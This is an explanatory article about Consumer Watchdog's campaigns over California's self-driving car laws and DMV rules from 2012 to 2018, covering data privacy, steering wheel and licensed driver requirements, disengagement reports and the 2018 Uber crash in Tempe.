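# Consumer Watchdog and California's rules for Google's self-driving cars, 2012 to 2018

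## The 2012 law and the people who fought over it

Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit advocacy group in Santa Monica, California. Between 2012 and 2018 it fought Google, and often the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), over how California should regulate self-driving cars. It first objected to the data the cars could record. From 2014 it also argued that every self-driving car needed a steering wheel and a licensed driver ready to use it, and in 2018 it condemned the state's decision to let companies test cars with nobody inside. These disputes all stemmed from Senate Bill 1298 (SB 1298), the 2012 law that permitted testing and left most of the hard decisions about public use to the DMV.

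The main events were these:

- May 30, 2012: Consumer Watchdog asks the Speaker of the State Assembly to add privacy protections to SB 1298, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-drive autos raise privacy concerns*.
- September 10, 2012: The group presses Governor Jerry Brown to veto the bill, as reported by Coe (2012), in *No Privacy In Driverless Car Bill, Consumer Group Says*.
- September 25, 2012: Brown signs it at Google's headquarters.
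- March 11, 2014: The group takes its privacy demand to the DMV, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Consumer Watchdog* (2014).
- May 19, 2014: State attorneys approve testing rules that require a human in the driver's seat, according to the Associated Press' *Self-Driving Car Testing Rules Adopted by California* (2014).
- September 16, 2014: The testing rules take effect, and the DMV issues permits to three companies for 29 vehicles, according to the Associated Press' *Self-driving cars now need a permit in California* (2014).
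- December 16, 2015: The DMV releases draft rules for public use, the earliest entry in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*.
- March 10, 2017: The DMV formally proposes rules for both public use and testing without a driver.
- February 26, 2018: The state approves those rules. They take effect on April 2, when 50 companies already hold permits to test with a driver, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

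### Consumer Watchdog and its campaign against Google

The consumer advocate Harvey Rosenfield founded the group in 1985, according to Consumer Watchdog's *About Us*. It worked mainly on insurance. Rosenfield wrote Proposition 103, an insurance measure that California voters passed in 1988, and the group challenged insurers' rate filings under it for decades. In a filing with the state's insurance commissioner, Consumer Watchdog (2018) listed its income as public contributions, grants, attorneys' fee awards and payments for taking part in regulatory proceedings. It had no formal members, but about 340,000 people and organizations subscribed to its emails. Jamie Court, its president, also chaired the board.

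John M. Simpson ran Consumer Watchdog's work on Google. He had edited foreign news at USA Today and the Los Angeles Times, and he joined the group in 2005 after his wife saw an advertisement for "hell-raisers." A 2010 Washington Post profile, which Consumer Watchdog reposted, put his budget at about $200,000, with money from the Rose Foundation and other charities that Simpson said had no corporate ties. Simpson said openly that privacy was a dull subject on Capitol Hill, and that a fight with the biggest brand in Silicon Valley made a better story and warned the whole industry. Adam Kovacevich, a Google spokesman, complained that the group seemed "more interested in grabbing headlines" than in constructive solutions.

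By 2012 the campaign was about four years old. In April 2010 Consumer Watchdog asked the US Justice Department for a broad antitrust investigation of Google and wanted it to break the company up or turn it into a public utility (Weintraub, 2010, *Watchdog calls for federal inquiry into Google*). That September the group bought time on a Times Square screen to promote a cartoon in which Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, drove an ice cream truck and spied on children. The group hoped the cartoon would win support for a national "Do Not Track Me" list, which it compared to the federal Do Not Call list for telemarketers.

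Between those two events Simpson testified before a House subcommittee (Simpson 2010, in *Web 2.0*). He cited Buzz, a Google social network that had exposed its users' frequent email contacts, and "Wi-Spy," the group's name for Google's collection of data from home wireless networks in 30 countries. He also complained more generally that people adopt new technology for its convenience before anyone has written rules to protect society from its harms. Two years later he and Court applied the same reasoning to cars.

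### Google's cars in 2012

Google had about a dozen self-driving cars on the road at any one time. In an August 2012 company post, *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*, Google said they had driven more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. Nobody outside the company could easily check this. The DMV did not know how many self-driving cars were on California's public roads until it began issuing permits in 2014. Google acknowledged that the cars could not yet handle snow or reliably interpret temporary construction signals. Its employees were about to start riding alone instead of in pairs, but they would stay in the driver's seat and take back control when necessary.

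Lenth (2013), in *Chapter 570*, a law review comment on the new statute, explained that the cars combined cameras, lasers, radar, satellite positioning and a computer, and that someone first had to drive each route by hand to map it. The equipment went into ordinary production models, the Toyota Prius and the Lexus RX450h, which had steering wheels and pedals. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at the bill signing that the company had no plans to build its own cars. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that Brin expected self-driving cars to be on the market within a decade. Consumer Watchdog's account of the signing, *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill*, quotes Brin as saying he could "count on one hand" the years until the technology was widely available.

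All of this testing was legal. California's Vehicle Code did not require a vehicle to be driven by a person, and Google's product manager, Anthony Levandowski, said the company stayed within the law by always keeping a driver behind the wheel. Consumer Watchdog asked the Assembly to block SB 1298 unless it added privacy protections, but Google could have kept testing under general traffic law even if the bill had failed.

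### The bill in the Legislature

Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat from Pacoima in Los Angeles, introduced SB 1298 in February 2012. His main argument was safety. Car accidents had killed 32,885 people in the United States in 2010, more than 2,700 of them in California, and a federal study had found driver error in nearly 80 percent of accidents. Padilla also wanted the rules in place before the cars went on sale. According to Lenth, he liked the example of the stop sign, which arrived twelve years after cars came into common use. Simpson agreed that the rules should come first but disagreed with Padilla about what they had to contain.

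Google lobbied for the bill, and some lawmakers tried out its self-driving Prius. The other registered supporters included the California Foundation for Independent Living Centers, an insurers' federation, a parts makers' association and two associations of fence builders. Two automakers' groups opposed the bill because they feared lawsuits over cars that another company had converted without the automakers' consent, as Google was doing. Under the final text, whoever installs the technology in a finished car counts as its "manufacturer," but the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers still complained on the day of the signing that the law gave carmakers no explicit protection.

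The sharpest doubts about driverless cars came from inside the Legislature. The June version of the bill required a licensed driver in the seat only until federal or state standards existed, and the requirement would expire on January 1, 2017 in any case. Howard Posner's *Bill Analysis* (2012) for the Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that some observers thought it premature to open any route to driverless operation before there was extensive experience on the road. The committee suggested removing those provisions. It reasoned that companies could test with drivers behind the wheel, and that "a future legislature" would almost certainly authorize driverless operation once the public had been assured that the cars were safe. The analysis also objected that a manufacturer could move from testing to public sale by certifying only that it had tested on public roads, which provided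 "no assurance that the technology is in any way safe or effective." The committee wanted an independent third party, such as the transportation institute at UC Berkeley or the Highway Patrol, to evaluate the test results.

Google's representative, Jon Ross, opposed the first suggestion at the hearing on June 25. He argued that Nevada and Florida had already allowed for driverless cars and that California would push companies to take their work elsewhere. Committee members replied that the companies should come back with better test data, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Says California Legislators Could Drive Away Robotic Cars*.

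Google largely won. The final law kept a route to driverless operation but gave the DMV control over it and required the agency to hold public hearings first. The law did not keep the requirement for independent evaluation, providing only that the DMV "may consult" the University of California or other experts when it writes its rules. The Legislature also adopted the committee's privacy proposal, which replaced limits on data collection with disclosure to buyers.

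The bill passed both chambers by wide margins. According to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012), the Senate passed it 37-0 on May 21, the Assembly passed it 74-2 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 33-0 the next day. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Bill Analysis* (2012) lists an Assembly floor vote of 51-25, but that was an August 24 vote on an amendment. Consumer Watchdog's account of the June hearing gives the Senate vote as 73-0, which cannot be right because the Senate has only 40 members.

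### What the law required

The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) added Section 38750 to the Vehicle Code. The bill defines an autonomous vehicle as one with built-in technology that can drive it "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator." Cars with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar aids do not count if they need a person to control or monitor them.

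Subdivision (b) covers testing. The manufacturer must choose the people who operate the car and hold insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million. A properly licensed driver, called the test driver, backup driver or safety driver, must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be capable of "taking over immediate manual control" if the technology fails or another emergency arises.

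Subdivision (c) covers everything else. Nobody may operate an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside a testing program until the DMV has approved an application from the manufacturer. The DMV later named this kind of use by the public "deployment." The manufacturer must certify, among other things, that

- the operator can easily switch the technology on and off, and an indicator in the cabin shows when it is on;
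- the car warns the operator of a failure and then either requires the operator to take over or, if the operator does not, can come to a complete stop;
- the operator can take control in several ways, "including, without limitation," through the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel;
- the technology meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the binding design rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA);
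- the manufacturer has already tested the technology on public roads.

The warning in the second item had critics from the start. Lenth cites Ralf Herrtwich, the head of a vehicle research laboratory, who thought that road emergencies arise too suddenly for a series of warnings to help. Donald Norman, a consultant on automation, compared drivers with airline pilots. A pilot has special training and perhaps a minute or two to respond at altitude, while a driver has neither and may not have been paying attention. This objection is a reason to distrust a car that depends on a person to take over in an emergency, and also a reason to doubt that putting a person in the seat makes the car safe.

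Subdivision (d) told the DMV to adopt regulations by January 1, 2015, including any standards it considered necessary for safe operation "with or without the presence of a driver inside the vehicle." The DMV could also limit the number of vehicles and create new license requirements. Under subdivision (e), it had to approve an application once it was satisfied that the vehicles were safe and that the manufacturer had followed the rules. If the vehicles could operate with nobody inside, the DMV could add requirements, including a person in the driver's seat if it found that necessary for safety. It also had to notify the Legislature of any such application, and its approval could not take effect until at least 180 days after the manufacturer applied.

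The statute did not make clear whether a self-driving car in California needed a steering wheel. A test driver had to be able to take manual control at once, so a test car plainly needed manual controls of some kind. The list of certifications mentioned a steering wheel, but only as an example of a control, and it presupposed an operator who could use it. Yet if the driver's seat was empty, the law defined the operator as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage," and that person could be outside the car. Federal standards limited what a manufacturer could leave out, and under subdivision (g) NHTSA's regulations prevailed over conflicting state rules, but NHTSA had no rules for self-driving technology. That left the DMV to decide whether the public could ride in a car without a driver, and what controls the car would need.

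On the day the law was signed, Consumer Watchdog objected that the Legislature had not required Google "to come back for final approval" before selling the cars. Digital Dealer ran the statement as *Google’s Driverless Car Law Poses Threat to Californians’ Safety and Privacy* (2012). The complaint was fair with regard to the Legislature, which had kept only a right to notice and, for driverless cars, a delay, but Google still needed approval from the DMV.

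The department later interpreted its powers broadly. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) said that SB 1298 had "contemplated" vehicles with no driver inside, and it proposed a separate permit for driverless testing (tests on public roads without a test driver in the vehicle). Subdivision (b) does not provide for such tests. The DMV's draft permit form relied instead on subdivision (c) and used its certifications on insurance, federal standards and the on-off switch. The form also required a communication link to a remote operator, a person outside the vehicle who engages or monitors its technology.

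### How the DMV makes a rule

From then on, Consumer Watchdog had to make its case mostly in rulemaking, the procedure by which a California agency turns a statute into detailed regulations. The agency first researches the subject and may circulate a draft and hold workshops. It begins the formal stage by publishing a notice with the proposed text and an initial statement of reasons, which explains the problem and why the agency considers each change necessary. The public then has at least 45 days to comment. The agency normally has to hold a hearing only if someone requests one in time, but SB 1298 required hearings for any rule on vehicles without a driver inside.

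If the agency makes substantial changes that people could have foreseen from the original notice, it must allow at least 15 more days for comments on them. It then writes a final statement of reasons, in which it answers each relevant comment by explaining either how it changed the rule or why it refused. It has one year from the notice to send the file to the Office of Administrative Law, the state body that checks whether agencies have followed the procedure. That office has 30 working days to approve or reject the rule, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?*

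This procedure had advantages for an advocacy group without votes in the Legislature. The group had several chances to object, and the agency could not ignore a comment, though it could reject one if it gave its reasons.

In developing rules for driverless testing and public use, the California DMV held workshops on a draft from December 2015 and a revised draft from September 2016. It formally proposed the rules in March 2017, held a hearing in Sacramento in April, revised them in October and again in November, and submitted the final package in January 2018. The department had adopted its earlier testing rules in good time, but its first draft on public use appeared almost a year after the Legislature's deadline for finished regulations.

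## The demand to limit what the cars record

In 2012 letters to the Assembly and the governor, Consumer Watchdog opposed SB 1298 only over privacy. It wanted limits on the information a car could collect about the people using it and on what Google could do with that information. The group told legislators that it supported driverless technology and expected it to become commonplace soon. It did not yet ask for a steering wheel or a driver in every car.

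### From a ban to opt-in consent

On May 30 Court and Simpson asked Assembly Speaker John A. Perez for an amendment to "ban all data collection by autonomous cars." Consumer Watchdog explained that the ban was aimed at data that a company collected and kept for marketing and other purposes, and that the cars could still communicate with satellites and other devices as needed to operate. Court and Simpson ended with a narrower condition. Nobody could compile a profile of a person's use of a car without that person's permission, and a company could not require this permission from anyone who wanted to buy or use the car.

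Simpson had a more workable version of the demand by June 25, when the Assembly Transportation Committee heard the bill. In Consumer Watchdog's *Don't Allow Google's Driverless Cars On Our Highways Without Strong Privacy Protection* (2012), he asked that the cars gather "only the data necessary to operate the vehicle" and keep it only as long as the car needed it. Any other use, such as advertising, would require the person to opt in first. He repeated the demand to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August.

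In a July article for the Sacramento Bee, however, Simpson went back to calling for a ban on "all personal data collection." The wording he proposed in June and August also left out a useful guarantee from the May letter, that someone who refused permission could still have the car.

The September letter asking Governor Brown for a veto, as published by Consumer Watchdog, reused most of the August text. The group widened its complaint only after Brown signed the bill. "Substantial safety and liability questions remain," Simpson said in a statement carried by Digital Dealer. The group compared the Legislature's haste with California's deregulation of electricity, which had ended in blackouts, but it did not identify any particular danger in the cars.

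The official analyses of the bill do not list Consumer Watchdog among its opponents. The Assembly's Transportation and Appropriations committees both listed "Consumer Alert" and two automakers' groups as opponents. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed no opponents in late August, and its list of supporters dated from May. The Transportation Committee described a request for the same limits and opt-in consent that Simpson wanted, but attributed it only to "privacy advocates."

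### Why the group distrusted Google

Consumer Watchdog began its case with Google's income. Court and Simpson wrote that advertising brought in 98 percent of the company's $38 billion in revenue, and that Google earned this money by compiling files on people's behavior and selling advertisers access to them. A record of someone's driving would make such a file more valuable, because it would show where the person lived, worked and shopped.

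Google's advertising revenue gave it a motive to use the cars' data for advertising, and legislators had good reason to ask what it planned to do with the data, but the motive was not evidence of a plan. In July Simpson called Google's refusal to accept limits "proof" that the company wanted to drive people to its advertisers. In August he explained the same refusal differently, saying that Google's engineers thought more data was always better and wanted no restrictions on data they might someday find a use for. A company could resist limits for that reason without having any advertising product in mind. The advertising argument also applied mainly to Google, while SB 1298 covered every manufacturer, including companies that made their money by selling cars.

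Google's past conduct was better evidence, and the letters relied most heavily on "Wi-Spy," which Simpson had already raised in Congress in 2010. Google's cars had been photographing streets for its Street View project, and Consumer Watchdog said in August that they had also taken emails, passwords, and health and banking information from tens of millions of networks. Google had blamed a rogue engineer, but documents from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) showed that the collection was part of the project's design. Google had also just admitted that it still held some of the data, almost two years after promising to delete it. The FCC fined the company $25,000. That August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, imposed a $22.5 million penalty on Google for getting around the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, in violation of an earlier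 agreement with the agency.

Street View was a close precedent, since it too involved Google's sensors on public roads, but Consumer Watchdog claimed more than the penalties supported. The FCC fined Google for obstructing its investigation, so the fine did not establish that Google's conduct was "the biggest wire-tapping scandal in history," as Simpson called it. The FTC penalty was more relevant to SB 1298 because Google had broken a formal privacy commitment, which gave legislators a good reason to want a binding rule instead of the company's assurances.

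Street View less clearly supported the rule Simpson wanted. The people whose data Google took were mostly at home, near the road. Opt-in consent would protect a self-driving car's owner or user, who cannot consent for the neighbors. The neighbors would have to rely on the other part of the demand, the limit on what the car could gather.

Simpson's last argument was for "Privacy by Design," in which engineers build protections into a product from the beginning. He cited the internet as a warning, since companies had tracked people online for years before the FTC called for a Do Not Track system that would let people refuse. The principle is sensible for a car full of cameras and other sensors, which would be expensive to redesign after it goes on sale. But the protections did not have to be in SB 1298. Section 38750 prohibited public use until the DMV had written its rules, so the state would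 have another chance to add them before anyone could buy a car. Simpson took that chance in March 2014, when he told a DMV workshop that it was "not too late" to add safeguards, according to MotorwayAmerica. The group's 2015 letter to the department also included a paragraph on privacy.

### Disclosure instead of limits

The Assembly Committee on Transportation accepted that restrictions on data collection "might be desirable," but questioned how a manufacturer would determine which data were "necessary for the operation of the vehicle." The committee proposed that manufacturers tell consumers what the car collected, so that each person could decide whether to buy it. This proposal became subdivision (h) of Section 38750, which requires the manufacturer to give the purchaser a written description of the information the technology collects.

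The objection had some force, because "necessary" could mean necessary for driving the car or also for improving it. To drive, a car has to know where it is now, but it does not need a trip log, a stored record of where it went and when. Engineers might still want the log to find out why the car keeps braking at one intersection, and they could reasonably say that this made the car safer.

The crash recorder required by SB 1298 was another difficult case for Simpson's limit. Under the law as enacted by the California Legislature, the recorder must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be preserved for three years. Investigators may need this record, but the car does not need it to drive, so a strict reading of the limit would have prohibited it. The Legislature could have made an exception for crashes and left the DMV to define the rest, but it dropped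 the limit entirely.

Disclosure gave people much less protection. Subdivision (h) would let a company keep the trip log indefinitely and use it for advertising if it told the purchaser that the car collected the information. The company would not have to explain what it did with the log or how long it kept it. Passengers and people who borrowed the car would receive no notice, and a purchaser who objected could only decline to buy. Simpson had already said on the day of the June hearing that a list of the data was not enough. In August he called the amendment "completely insufficient" because it gave the user no control over what the car gathered or how a company used it.

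### The DMV's privacy rule

The DMV returned to the question in its 2018 rules for public use. Section 228.24 of the California Code of Regulations, *Information Privacy* (2018), covers personal information that a vehicle does not need for safe operation. The manufacturer must either anonymize the information or tell the driver in writing what it collects and how it will use it. If the vehicle does not need a driver, the manufacturer must tell the passengers instead.

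The requirement is stricter when the manufacturer sells or leases the vehicle to a customer. Unless the manufacturer anonymizes the information, it must get written approval from the registered owner or lessee to collect it, and it cannot deny anyone use of the vehicle for withholding that approval.

The table below applies each proposal and rule to the trip log, assuming that the car does not need the log to operate safely.

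| Proposal or rule | Car that a customer buys or leases | Driverless ride service |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Watchdog, May 2012 | No log for marketing; no personal profile without permission; refusal does not cost the customer the car | Same limits for passengers |
| Consumer Watchdog, June and August 2012 | No log beyond what the car needs to operate; opt-in consent for any other use of its data | Same limits for passengers |
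| Subdivision (h), 2012 | Company can keep the log if it tells the purchaser that the car collects it | No notice to passengers |
| Section 228.24, 2018 | Company needs written approval or must anonymize the log | Company must inform passengers in writing or anonymize the log |

In its 2018 *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said a special rule was necessary because California's existing privacy laws covered information that identified a person, but not what a vehicle might record about its typical use, including when a person drove and where they commonly went. In 2012, Court and Simpson had feared that the cars would record similar information. When a commenter suggested making privacy disclosures at the dealership, the DMV replied that not every user of an autonomous vehicle would be a purchaser.

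Much of the opposition to section 228.24 came from people who thought it too strict. One commenter called it unprecedented to require a technology company to serve people who refused reasonable privacy terms. The DMV answered that the company could let those people use the car and anonymize their information.

TechFreedom, a technology policy group that filed joint comments with three other organizations in April 2017, objected that the DMV's idea of "necessary" data was too narrow. Its president, Berin Szóka, argued that insurance for autonomous vehicles would not work if users had to opt in before anyone could share the information needed to process a claim. He preferred the FTC's approach, which infers consent to uses of data that customers would expect.

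The crash recorder answers part of this objection, because the law requires it whether or not the owner consents. But the *Final Statement of Reasons* notes that under existing law only the owner can retrieve such data, except under a court order, to improve vehicle safety, or for service and repairs. An insurer might also need information that the recorder does not hold. If the DMV insisted on opt-in consent, Szóka, a critic of the rule, wanted it to apply only to things consumers did not expect, such as the use of their precise location for marketing. That use of data had worried Consumer Watchdog from the start.

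For people who buy or lease a car, section 228.24 met much of the group's demand. Identifiable information that the car does not need can be collected only with their approval, and they can refuse and still use the car, as the May 2012 letter had asked. It is uncertain whether the group can take credit for this. The DMV listed Simpson among the people who sent written comments in 2017, but it arranged its answers by subject and did not identify who made each point.

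The rule fell short in other respects. It does not limit how long a company can keep the data. A driverless ride service tells passengers what it collects but does not need their approval. Simpson also wanted to restrict each use of the data, so that a company could not use information gathered for driving in advertising without consent. Section 228.24 applies only to information that is unnecessary for safe operation. A car's location while it is driving is plainly necessary, so the section does not stop the manufacturer from using it for something else later. The section also does not define "necessary", so manufacturers still have to answer the question that the Assembly committee raised in 2012.

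California has since revised its regulations without changing much of this. The state approved a broad set of new rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The adopted text, the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, moves the privacy rule to section 228.28, uses the number 228.24 for the suspension of permits, and replaces "registered owner or lessee" with "end user." The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules defines an end user as a person who owns or leases the vehicle and is not the manufacturer of its driving system. The written approval requirement therefore still covers only vehicles that the manufacturer sells or leases, and the rules still don't limit how long the manufacturer can keep the data.

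The 2026 rules do require companies to give the state more information. After a collision, the DMV can ask for camera footage and technical data from the preceding 30 seconds. Manufacturers must also report each vehicle's mileage every quarter and describe any incident in which a driverless vehicle becomes immobilized. For privately owned cars in non-commercial use, manufacturers can omit the vehicle identification number from both reports and the time and location from the immobilization report.

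## The demand for a steering wheel and a licensed driver

California's first testing rules, which took effect on September 16, 2014, already included the protection Consumer Watchdog wanted for the public. They implemented SB 1298's requirement that a test driver be ready to take over. Government Technology reported that the driver had to complete a training program and that the company had to verify it had tested the technology under controlled conditions. Companies also had to report every disengagement, when a car was switched out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required it.

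In May 2014, a little more than a week after the state approved these rules, Google announced in *Just press go* that its new prototypes would have no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, so a test driver could not drive them. They would have two seats, buttons to start and stop, and a top speed of 25 mph. Google planned to build about a hundred and hoped to run a small pilot program in California within a couple of years. Its safety drivers would first test versions with manual controls. According to the Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014), the company had noticed that employees who used its self-driving Lexuses relaxed so much that they might not be ready to take over in an emergency, so it decided to build a car that would not need them to.

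### From a waiting period to a driver in every car

On June 10 Simpson wrote to the DMV's director, Jean Shiomoto. He complained that people in Google's new car would have no way to take control in an emergency, and he asked that the rules for public use require at least a year of testing under DMV regulation, followed by at least six months to analyze the results. By his calculation, reported in The Auto Channel's *Are We Ready for the Driverless Car?* (2014), the DMV could then approve a car for the public no earlier than July 1, 2016.

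The July 1 date depended on the DMV's reporting calendar. A company that received a permit on September 16, 2014 would complete a year of testing in September 2015, but its first disengagement report would cover the period through November 30, 2015 and was not due until January 1, 2016, six months before July 1.

The proposal was reasonable, since the DMV was going to collect the reports anyway and had little else to judge the cars by. Simpson blamed the Legislature for setting the same deadline for the testing rules and the rules for public use, which left no time to learn from the tests. But his proposed waiting period included no performance standard, so a company could have driven very little, or badly, for a year and still met the requirement.

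By March 2015 the DMV had missed the Legislature's deadline. In a second letter to Shiomoto, which Consumer Watchdog summarized in a press release, Simpson kept the year and the six months he had already asked for, but wrote that "most importantly" a driverless vehicle must let a licensed driver take control when necessary. He wrote that cars that did not allow this "should be banned from California's highways." The ban would last until every car on the road drove itself, according to a Sacramento Business Journal article that Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Consumer Group*.

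Simpson supported the demand with a list of things Google's cars could not do:

- drive in snow or heavy rain;
- interpret hand signals from police officers or other drivers;
- reliably read a traffic light with the sun behind it;
- recognize a large pothole or an open manhole, or expect a traffic light that workers had installed overnight;
- drive a route that Google had not mapped in detail;
- reliably tell a pedestrian from a branch blowing in the wind.

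A company can deal with some of these weaknesses by restricting where and when the car drives, such as by keeping it off unmapped roads and out of the snow. Open manholes and misread traffic lights are a better reason to require a driver, because the car may not detect the problem. But the driver then has to notice the danger without a warning.

Simpson told the Business Journal that he had compiled the list from public studies and news articles. He acknowledged that Google might have fixed some of the problems since, though he had seen no evidence of it. He thought engineers might eventually perfect cars that drove themselves with "one hundred percent safety," a standard human drivers came nowhere near meeting. Until then, he thought, people would have to remain responsible for preventing accidents.

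### The December 2015 draft

The California DMV's first draft of the public rules, *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), gave Consumer Watchdog nearly everything it wanted on this point. The draft required the operator to be a licensed driver with a special certificate, to monitor the car at all times, to be able to take over immediately, and to answer for any traffic violations. Manufacturers would receive three-year permits, could lease the cars but not sell them, and would need an outside organization to test each vehicle's driving. The draft excluded cars that could operate without a driver, which the DMV promised to address in later rules.

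Pritchard (2015) reported in *Eye on safety, California sets rules for self-driving cars* that the cars would also need a steering wheel. Google said it was "gravely disappointed." Ron Medford, the safety chief for Google's project, had said in September that the technology was "close to working pretty damn well." Simpson said the DMV had done exactly what it should. Lieutenant Governor Gavin Newsom sided with Google and warned that the rules might drive the industry to other states.

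The DMV excluded driverless cars because manufacturers needed "more experience in testing driverless vehicles on public roads," but its own testing rules required a driver in every test car. No company could therefore get that experience in California. The DMV later created a separate permit for driverless testing to address this.

On January 28, 2016, at a DMV workshop in Sacramento, Simpson endorsed the draft and its requirement of a working steering wheel, gas pedal and brake. Three months later he took the demand to NHTSA, which was writing national guidelines. At the agency's public meeting at Stanford on April 27, he gave a steering wheel and ten written questions to Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, according to Consumer Watchdog. In two of them, he asked what would happen to a passenger if the computer suddenly went offline in a car with no controls, and how Google would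 prove that its cars were safer than existing ones. Simpson also complained that Google would not release its own video of one of its cars hitting a bus that February.

### What Google and disabled people answered

Simpson's premises were that the technology still failed in ordinary traffic and that a person in the driver's seat could catch the failures. If both were true, a car would be more dangerous without that person.

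Google mostly disputed the second premise. At the early 2016 workshops, Urmson warned the DMV not to assume that a car was safer with a driver in it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Self-Driving Cars*. The company considered the handover from software to driver itself dangerous, as Robohub's *California’s new DMV regulations may kill the state’s robocar lead* (2015) explained. The better the software becomes, the less often the driver has to act, and the harder it is to keep paying attention.

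This was a good reason to doubt that the draft would work as the DMV intended. The operators it required would be ordinary owners on their way to work, and Google had seen its own employees stop paying attention. But that did not justify removing the driver. If the software fails often, even an inattentive driver may catch some failures that would otherwise go uncorrected. Google also had to show that the software could drive safely on its own.

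Advocates for blind people objected at the workshops for a different reason. Under the draft, a blind person could use a self-driving car only with a licensed driver aboard, just as with an ordinary car. The same was true of older people who had given up driving, a group Google said it was designing the prototype for. The requirement would have removed the technology's main benefit for these people. Their objection did not answer Simpson's safety argument, but it strengthened the case against requiring a driver for longer than safety made necessary.

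### What the disengagement reports showed

Simpson's best evidence for the first premise came from the companies. In Consumer Watchdog's *Google's Own Robot Car "Disengagement" Report Shows Need For Driver Behind Wheel* (2016), he noted that Google's technology had handed control to the test driver 272 times in 15 months, and that the driver had felt compelled to intervene another 69 times. He asked how Google could propose a car without a driver given that record. The 341 disengagements occurred over 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles.

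Unusual conditions caused only a minority of the failures. AutoConnectedCar's *Self-driving car failures should keep human driver DMV rules says Consumer Watchdog* listed 119 cases in which the car misperceived an object, such as an overhanging branch, and 55 in which it made an unwanted maneuver, such as getting too close to a parked car. Reckless behavior by other people accounted for 23 cases, weather for 13 and road construction for three.

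Two years later Consumer Watchdog made the same case with the 2017 reports. According to its *New CA Rules Make Dangerous Video Game Out of Robot Car Testing*, 44 of GM Cruise's 105 disengagements happened when its cars failed to respond properly to other drivers. The table gives the disengagement rates for some of the companies Simpson cited. The 2017 mileage for Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, is calculated from its disengagement count and published rate.

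| Company | Reporting period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | First report, to November 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Nissan | First report, to November 2015 | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Bosch | First report, to November 2015 | 934 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Waymo | 2017 | about 352,500 | 63 | 5,596 |
| GM Cruise | 2017 | 131,675 | 105 | 1,254 |
| Nissan | 2017 | 5,007 | 24 | 209 |
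| Drive.ai | 2017 | 6,572 | 151 | 44 |

A disengagement is not a crash, and usually not a near miss. A test driver who is unsure what the car will do next should take over, and nobody then learns whether the car would have coped alone. For its first report, Google estimated what would have happened. The Regulatory Review reported that 13 of the incidents would have led to an accident if no person had intervened. That is only 4 percent of the total, but also about one likely accident every 32,600 miles. Simpson could have argued more strongly from these 13 incidents than from all 341, because they bear on both premises: the car would have crashed, and the test driver prevented it.

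His totals also didn't show how quickly the technology was changing. Google's cars averaged 785 miles between disengagements in the last quarter of 2014 and 5,318 in the last quarter of 2015.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because a company can improve its rate by choosing easy roads or worsen it by deliberately testing difficult situations. This makes it hard to interpret the 2017 figures, on which Waymo's cars look almost 130 times as dependable as Drive.ai's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, add that California never defined the requirement precisely enough for companies to report uniformly. Tesla reported no disengagements in the first round and did not say how far it had driven. Simpson saw part of this problem, and compared the self-reporting to Volkswagen testing its own diesel cars. He wanted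 the companies to release video and technical data, which would have let outsiders judge each incident.

In its 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said it had removed disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights." Companies must now report only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. This excludes the routine and precautionary takeovers that inflated the old counts. It also requires companies to judge what counts as a malfunction, since a car can misread a cyclist without any part obviously failing.

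### A backup driver in Arizona

The hardest test of the second premise came on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car with a backup driver in the seat killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

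The car was traveling at 45 mph at night on a lighted road when a woman began to walk across it, pushing a bicycle. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down toward her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

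The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. That supports Simpson's position, because a person could have caught the software's failure. But the agency also called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency," the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Google had warned about this problem, which in Tempe affected an operator who was on the job rather than a commuter in a leased car.

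The crash also showed that a driver requirement can weaken other protections. Uber left emergency braking to the operator and did too little to make sure she was watching. Removing her from the car without changing anything else would not have saved the pedestrian. Google's test drivers prevented 13 likely accidents, so the second premise is sometimes true, but only while the driver is paying attention. A rule that relies on a driver must therefore also address inattention. The 2015 draft called for training and constant monitoring of the road, but a tired or bored owner could easily stop watching.

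### Crash rates without a driver

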